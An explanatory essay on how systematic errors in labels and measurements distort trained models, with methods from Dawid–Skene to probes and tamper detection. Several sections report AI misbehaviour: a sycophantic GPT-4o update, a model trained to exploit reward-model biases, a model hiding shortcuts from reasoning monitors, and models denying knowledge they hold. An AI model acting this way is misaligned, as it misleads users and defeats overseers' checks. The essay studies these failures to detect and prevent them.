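Suppose a proper repair at a garage is worth 8 to a customer but looks like a 6, because most of the work is out of sight. A cheap part that looks new is worth 3 but looks like a 7.5. A proper repair with an hour of unnecessary paperwork is worth 7 and looks like a 7. The cheap part gets the highest customer rating. Lang and colleagues would call this deceptive inflation, which means that the customer ends up with too high an opinion of the work, whether or not anyone intended it. If the cheap part is unavailable, the repair with paperwork gets the highest rating. The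 customer then has an accurate picture, but the repair is worth one point less to her than it would have been without the paperwork. They call this overjustification.

The reward model and the rater's reasoning are both faultless, so the error comes from the limits on what she can observe. The result is a theorem about perfect optimisation, so it establishes the direction of the error but not its size in any real system.

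### ChatGPT's withdrawn update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

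Most of the fault probably lay with the raters, who were the users. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply at the time, and people like agreement. The trial could not expose the problem because it relied on much the same reactions as the new reward did. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgment, and it was justified. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, so it is unknown how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused.

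### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

These cases don't show whether a system has learned particular habits that score well or has learned to aim at the score itself, as Wentworth expects. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic deliberately built a model that aims at the score.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting most of the biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. Separately learned habits would not have produced this, so the model had apparently connected the biases through something like the idea of what reward models score highly.

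Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had access to its internal workings and training data found the problem, and the one that could only talk to it did not.

The researchers created the problem on purpose, so neither a rater nor a reward model was at fault. The experiment shows that a language model can generalise from a description of the measurement process to new ways of scoring well. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce this generalisation, because ordinary training doesn't begin with a set of documents about the reward model's weaknesses. However, pretraining data does contain a lot of text about reward models.

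### Penalising written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. This makes the written reasoning a measurement of the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

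During a small training run that was not part of any production model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

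If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. But this was a single small run, and the features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

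This failure differs from the one with the simulated hand, where the camera angle was misleading before training began. The written reasoning was a fairly good measurement at first, mentioning almost nine in ten shortcuts, and it got worse because the model was optimised against it. Checking its accuracy before training would have found little wrong.

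## Ways to separate the quantity from the measurement process

Developers can't separate a target quantity from a systematic error using labels alone, so every method depends on extra information. They can get this from an account of how the labels arose, changes to the measurement process, a few better measurements, or the internals of a trained model.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

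In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several raters is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Their method assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated for any given true answer, in which case accurate raters will agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer thousands of yes-or-no questions. Half the true answers are yes, and each rater is as likely to miss a yes as a no. Ann agrees with Ben on 66% of questions and with Cal on 66%, while Ben and Cal agree on 58%. Define a rater's skill as twice her accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are unrelated, then for any two raters

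2 × agreement rate − 1 = product of their skills

The three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her skill, 0.64. Her skill is therefore 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Cal are each right 70% of the time. (Three raters who were usually wrong could produce the same agreement rates, so the calculation also assumes that they do better than chance.)

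These accuracies change how a developer should count votes. When Ben and Cal both disagree with Ann, the probability that Ann is right is

(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 62%

so the majority is more likely to be wrong.

Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of raters and classes, and gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

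The method fails when raters share their errors. Suppose Ben and Cal are still right 70% of the time but make the same mistakes, perhaps because both choose the longer answer. They agree on every question, and Ann still agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The formula then estimates Ben's and Cal's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 66%, so the best rater appears to be the worst. If all three made the same mistakes, the formula would estimate 100% accuracy for each of them.

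### Correcting labels with a noise matrix

A noise matrix is a table of error rates that extends the earlier equation for yes-or-no labels to any number of classes. Its entry T(i, j) is the probability that a case whose true class is *i* receives the label *j*. The frequency of each label at an input is then

P(label j | x) = Σ P(true class i | x) × T(i, j)

where the sum runs over all the true classes. With as many equations as classes, a developer who knows T can usually solve for the true probabilities. In matrix notation,

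true probabilities = (Tᵀ)⁻¹ × label frequencies

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. For example, suppose labelling software records 20% of pneumonia cases as healthy and 10% of healthy people as having pneumonia. If 45% of X-rays of a certain kind carry the pneumonia label, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45, and the true probability π is 50%.

Developers can also leave the labels unchanged and apply T during training. The network predicts probabilities for the true class, the software multiplies them by Tᵀ, and the loss compares the result with the recorded labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions that minimise this loss are the true probabilities.

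The correction magnifies random error. In the pneumonia example, an error of one percentage point in the label frequency becomes an error of 1.4 points in π. If both error rates were 40%, the same error would become five points, and a developer would need roughly 25 times as many labels to compensate.

A single matrix also assumes the same error rates for every input, which is a worse problem. If the software misses 5% of pneumonia cases at one hospital and 35% at another, a matrix with the average rate of 20% is wrong for both. The developer also has to obtain T, and estimating it from the agreement between raters brings back the problem of shared errors. If all the raters make the same mistakes, the estimated error rates are zero and the correction leaves the labels unchanged.

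### Fitting structures to the measurements

Developers who have a forward model of an instrument can search for a state of the world that would produce the raw reading, instead of relying on labels that someone else inferred from that reading.

Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold*, applied this idea to proteins. They used AlphaFold3, which generates a structure by starting from random atomic positions and removing the randomness in small steps. By Bayes' rule,

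P(structures | sequence, data) ∝ P(data | structures) × P(structures | sequence)

AlphaFold3 supplies the last factor, and the forward model supplies the one before it. For a crystal, the software calculates the density map that each candidate structure would produce, averages these maps and compares the average with the measured map. At each step it shifts the atoms to reduce the mismatch. The team generated the structures as a set because the measured map is an average over many molecules, so no single structure has to match it.

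Large sets of structures tended to fit the noise in the measurements, which produced broken bonds and overlapping atoms. The team therefore discarded the worst ones, adjusted the rest with a standard physical model, and kept the subset that best explained the data.

The most convincing test used ubiquitin, a small protein well studied by NMR. The researchers guided AlphaFold3 with distances between atoms from one kind of NMR experiment, then checked the results against another kind, which measures how much each part of the backbone moves. The correlation with the measured motion was 0.47 without guidance, 0.52 when they guided each structure separately and 0.72 when they guided the structures together as a set. The guidance didn't use the motion data, so the improvement isn't just a closer fit to the same data, but the test covers only one protein.

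The method can also recover information that database entries leave out. *Density-guided AlphaFold reveals unmodeled alternative turn conformations in protein structures* (Zhang, Maddipatla and colleagues) used density maps to find backbone positions missing from the deposited models.

Errors in the forward model become systematic errors in the result. The NMR signal used for ubiquitin depends on the average of 1/distance⁶, but Maddipatla and colleagues simplified this by treating the measurement as an average distance. If two atoms spend half their time 3 Å apart and half 6 Å apart, their average distance is 4.5 Å, but the signal is the same as for a constant distance of about 3.4 Å. The team only required distances to fall within a range, which should absorb some of this error.

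The work appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026. AIhub's *Towards experiment-guided AlphaFold* reports that the team wants to use the resulting structures to retrain the predictor. Any remaining error in the forward model would then enter the training labels.

### Perfect data and a biased predictor

Even with a correct forward model, the prior in Bayes' rule still comes from a network trained on the database. Chrispens, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *sampleworks*, tested how much this matters. They took 791 segments from 40 database entries in which crystallographers had recorded more than one position for the same part of a protein. Developers normally train predictors on just one of these positions, so the predictors had seen the alternative only if it was the main position in another entry.

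For each segment, the team simulated a noise-free map of an equal mixture of two positions and used it to guide three predictors similar to AlphaFold3. The same calculation produced the maps and guided the predictors, so neither noise nor a faulty forward model could explain a failure.

| Share of predicted sets of structures | Without guidance | With light guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the map well (correlation of at least 0.8) | 45.4% | 96.0% |
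| Represent both positions (score of at least 0.5) | 1.6% | 10.9% |

Guidance nearly always produced a good fit to the map, but seldom the right mixture of structures. Some sets matched the map better because they captured one position more accurately. Others contained different positions whose combined density resembled the target, and checking the fit alone would not have revealed either failure.

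The predictors were also biased toward whichever position was more common in their training data, and guidance reduced this bias but did not remove it. For the enzyme PTP1B, 167 of 255 related structures in one predictor's training data were closer to the second position, and that predictor favoured it both before and after guidance. Stronger guidance distorted the structures and eventually worsened even the fit to the map.

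The search may be part of the problem, because the software may have to push atoms through a region where the map shows no density to move a loop from one position to the other. Chrispens and colleagues expect that adjusting the predictor's internal representation instead of the atoms would work better. But the experiment shows that a good forward model doesn't automatically remove biases a network learned from its labels.

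### A formula for unreliable raters

Developers have no forward model of human raters, but they can make assumptions about when a rater is reliable. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes changing the Bradley–Terry formula to reflect how well a rater's choice is likely to match her real preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

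A simple formula of this kind is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × [r(A) − r(B)] )

where β is 1 for a question the rater understands well and 0 for one on which she can only guess. Her guesses then have no effect on the scores, and training relies on the comparisons she could judge.

The developer has to get β from outside the comparisons. A rater who prefers one answer 88% of the time fits both a two-point lead with a β of 1 and a four-point lead with a β of 0.5. A low β only reduces the influence of a choice, so it can't correct a rater who reliably chooses the wrong answer. For the rater who likes long answers, the developer could add a length term, w × [L(A) − L(B)], and leave it out of the reward. But her choices would be the same if she really valued length, so the developer can't tell from them whether leaving it out is right.

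In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

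| What the long-answer rater might want | How she would have to be choosing |
|---|---|
| Good answers | Sensibly, but with a bias towards length |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the choices she makes | Always against her own wishes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

Only the first row seems reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations won't select it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must be at least about as long as a description of that behaviour, and the last three rows are little longer than that. The first row is longer because it also has to separate her wants from her biases. Reversing both her wants and how she pursues them, so that she wants bad answers but acts to avoid them, adds almost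 nothing to the first row's length.

This part of the argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Developers can still make progress, but they need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, which they can't get from observation. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, most people would accept that padding doesn't make an answer better, and this is enough to rule out part of the long-answer rater's behaviour as evidence of what she values.

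### Changing the process on purpose

If a reading changes when only the instrument changes, the target quantity can't have caused the change. But comparing instruments reveals only how their errors differ. It doesn't reveal an error they have in common, such as the length bonus that two groups of raters shared.

In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) compare radiation detectors with one another to detect tampering, which matters for nuclear inspections. An earlier version of their method recorded how a trusted detector responded under randomly chosen settings and looked for later changes. But once the detector had left trusted hands, nobody could record a trusted response at new settings. Comparing it with other detectors avoids this problem. However, the normal difference between detectors changes with the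 settings, so inspectors may need a more complicated test than a fixed threshold.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a similar idea for the imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Developers could install extra cameras whose footage the AI never has to predict, and show that footage to the people who answer the training questions. The extra cameras might expose tampering that the others miss. But a capable model might work out what the extra cameras would show, and a human simulator could then predict what someone watching all the cameras would believe.

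Training on data from many instruments helps if the model can't distinguish between them. If it can, as networks could with X-rays from different hospitals, it may learn a separate error for each instrument. Developers can remove the correlation between source and label by balancing the data so that each hospital or scanner has the same share of positive cases, but they need to know which feature to balance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several methods of correcting such problems, and all but one need labels that show which examples contain the misleading feature.

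Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, introduced a method that doesn't need group labels. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them will fit most training images with that rule and memorise the exceptions individually. Small disturbances easily change the memorised predictions, so Kumar applied the same small disturbance to every image and looked for predictions that flipped. Giving the images with flipped predictions more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

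Giving exceptions more weight works because their labels are correct. With the rater who favors long answers, some exceptions would be cases where she noticed that the shorter answer was much better, but others would be slips, and the extra weight would amplify both. If she never chose a shorter answer, there would be no exceptions.

Editing one feature of an input, such as by padding an answer, directly tests whether a model responds to that feature, as long as the edit doesn't change the target quantity or add artifacts. RoentMod's edits to X-rays may not fully meet either condition.

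Adding noise to the input is cruder, but it doesn't require the developer to identify the trace, as long as the trace is much finer than the useful signal. Suppose the trace has a standard deviation of 0.02 Å and the signal has one of 1 Å. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 Å then makes up half the variance of the blurred trace but only 0.04% of the variance of the blurred signal. ProteinMPNN was trained with noise for this reason. Noise doesn't help when the trace is length, which is at least as easy to detect as quality.

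After changing the measurement process, developers should check results for separate groups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined tests on new kinds of data, where models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher too. It found that overall averages hid coherent subsets of the test data where this pattern did not hold.

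### A few good labels and many cheap ones

Reference measurements avoid many of these difficulties, but they are expensive. Suppose a company wants to know the average quality of its system's answers. A careful expert rating costs $50 and is right on average, while a quick rating costs 50 cents and is one point too high on average. Both have a standard deviation of 2 points across answers.

With $10,000, the company could buy 20,000 quick ratings and get a very precise average that is a point too high. It could instead buy 200 careful ratings, whose average would typically be off by 0.14 points. Or it could combine them:

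estimate = average of all quick ratings + average of (careful − quick) on answers with both

If the difference between the two ratings of an answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, then 5,000 quick ratings and 150 careful ones together cost $10,000 and give a typical error of about 0.09 points. Reaching that precision with careful ratings alone would cost about $27,000. The quick ratings help because they track the careful ones fairly closely. If the differences varied as much as the ratings themselves, the quick ratings would not improve the estimate.

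Correcting a reward model is harder, because the developer needs to know how the error depends on the answer. If the pattern is simple, the developer can estimate it without many careful ratings. Suppose quick raters add 0.5 points per 100 words, half the answers have 100 words and half have 500, and the remaining differences between quick and careful ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 careful ratings, the developer can estimate the length bonus to within about 0.05 points per 100 words. But the calculation corrects only for features the developer includes. If quick raters also reward a confident tone, and tone is unrelated to length, the corrected model will keep that bias.

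The choice of which answers to rate carefully also matters. A common strategy is to pick the cases where the model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows with a small example why this can fail. A model that has learned a misleading feature can be confidently wrong across a large region. Under this strategy, raters never check those cases and instead check uncertain ones that the model already gets right.

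Checking a reward model's highest-scoring answers is a better way to find its errors than checking a random sample. The hypothetical blind-spot model gave a top score to one worthless answer in 1,000, so a random sample of 100 answers would include a worthless one only about 10% of the time. If the developers instead used the model to score five batches of 1,000 answers and carefully rated only the top answer in each, they would find at least one worthless answer 99% of the time. These five ratings wouldn't be representative, so the developers couldn't also use them to estimate the average error.

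Developers can also use references to choose between rules that fit the original labels equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) trains a set of models that all fit the original labels but disagree as much as possible on new inputs. A small number of correct labels for the new inputs then show which model to keep. If one model tracks quality and another tracks length, the correct label for an excellent short answer can show which is which. The method fails if every model in the set has learned some part of the measurement process.

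A reference measurement is most useful when its errors have different causes from the errors in the original labels. The knee study used patients' reports of pain, which are a noisy measure of joint damage but don't depend on what radiologists learned to look for. A second radiologist's labels would have agreed more closely with the first's but been less informative.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

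A model's output may follow its training labels even if its internal activations contain the right answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read that answer directly from the activations. Its training is ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's in the diamond example. If the model answers correctly throughout the probe's training, the probe could learn to predict either the truth or the model's output.

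Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model learns the quantity or the measurement process. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For sums, the error was to accept a result only if its first digit was one too high. For reviews, it was to judge the sentiment by checking for words from a list of positive ones.

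The team trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions, always with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. The best kind of probe predicted the true answer with an average AUC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's own labels had an AUC of 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had an AUC of 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between the two. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

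Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed what the model was going to say. Some probes were trained to find a pattern that reversed when a statement was negated, which didn't require labelled answers. These recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but adding the rest of the data, including data from the unreliable context, lowered this to 15% or 36%, depending on the method.

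These results suggest that training a model to make an error need not erase its representation of the right answer. But each of these models also had to answer correctly as Alice, so training favored keeping that representation. A reward model trained on one group of raters has no equivalent of Alice. It may still represent quality separately from length because of its pretraining, but the experiment doesn't test this.

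A probe is also a learned measurement, so it carries the same risks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept they are supposed to detect.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had switched to Bob's way of answering, without trying to recover the truth. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged outputs that didn't fit it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center had proposed a more ambitious form of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its method would find the normal reason why measurements look good, then test whether that reason still applies to a new case.

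The 0.95 was probably too optimistic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging examples without it. They replaced the two names with 16 names for each way of answering, and tested detectors on names that were not in the detectors' training data. When they compared the two setups using one detector, it performed the same or worse with the new names on every task but one. The table gives average AUCs across detectors for some of the tasks on which the models had learned both ways of answering.

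| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but could be no better than chance elsewhere, and a detector that worked on one model could fail on another. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be good enough when mistakes do little harm, but not yet when the stakes are high.

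Other researchers have looked for knowledge that a model conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without examining the model's internals. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several ways of examining activations, reports finding the relevant knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. Interpreting that figure requires the rate of false alarms, because a method that reports hidden knowledge too readily will also report it where there is none.

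### Detecting falsified measurements

Sometimes several measurements agree because something has interfered with all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether a model's internal knowledge can reveal such interference. In one, short computer programs simulate a robber and a guard acting on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are as hard as a diamond, as shiny as one and described as one. In some programs, a hard rock has replaced the diamond and altered code falsifies the other two readings.

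The developer gets a trusted set of simple cases, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where they may not. The task is to distinguish cases where all the measurements are positive and correct from cases where all are positive and false, without any true labels from the untrusted set.

One method looks for failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. A probe can learn what such cases look like inside the model and then search for the same pattern in cases where all the measurements agree.

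On the diamond programs, four methods did better than simple baselines. On stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the failed-tampering probe did best, though still far worse than a probe trained on true labels. Some simple probes trained only on trusted stories ranked the falsified cases above the real ones. On the most realistic dataset, where the measurements are test results for computer programs, no method did much better than the baselines.

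The failed-tampering probe learns from examples of failed tampering, so it depends on measurements that can fail separately. The program tests provided no clear examples, and a system that always falsified either all of the measurements or none of them wouldn't provide any either. Raters who share a bias pose the same problem because they produce few disagreements that might expose the bias.

### Which methods work for human values

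For factual questions, most of these methods apply to human raters much as they do to instruments. For questions of value, Dawid and Skene's method is the least suitable, because it treats disagreement as error. If 60 raters always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer detailed ones, it will mark short answers as correct and the other 40 raters as almost always wrong. Developers can use it to find careless raters, but only on questions where they expect careful people to agree.

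An adjusted Bradley–Terry formula is more useful if its assumptions concern the rater's circumstances. It can reasonably give less weight to a choice she made in ten seconds, or on a subject she knows nothing about. Assumptions about which of her values are mistakes are much harder to defend, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that her choices can't show whether those assumptions are correct.

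Changing the measurement process carries over better to judging answers. Nearly everyone would agree that an answer is no better for appearing on the left or right of the screen, and most would agree that empty padding doesn't improve it. So developers can remove these influences without a complete theory of what people value. The method becomes contentious with features such as warmth or bluntness, because changing them may change how good the answer is.

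Probes for values are harder to check than probes for facts. All the questions in the quirky-model experiments had factual answers, so the team could check what the probes had found. A developer could train a probe for values on cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as needless cruelty, and apply it to disputed ones. But without correct answers for the disputed cases, the developer couldn't check whether the probe had found a general concept of value or only features the easy cases share.

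Reference judgments from people with more time and information are probably the best available check, although choosing those people means deciding whose values count. Developers need to keep some of these judgments out of training and collect new ones as the system changes, since its wrong answers can become more convincing during training.
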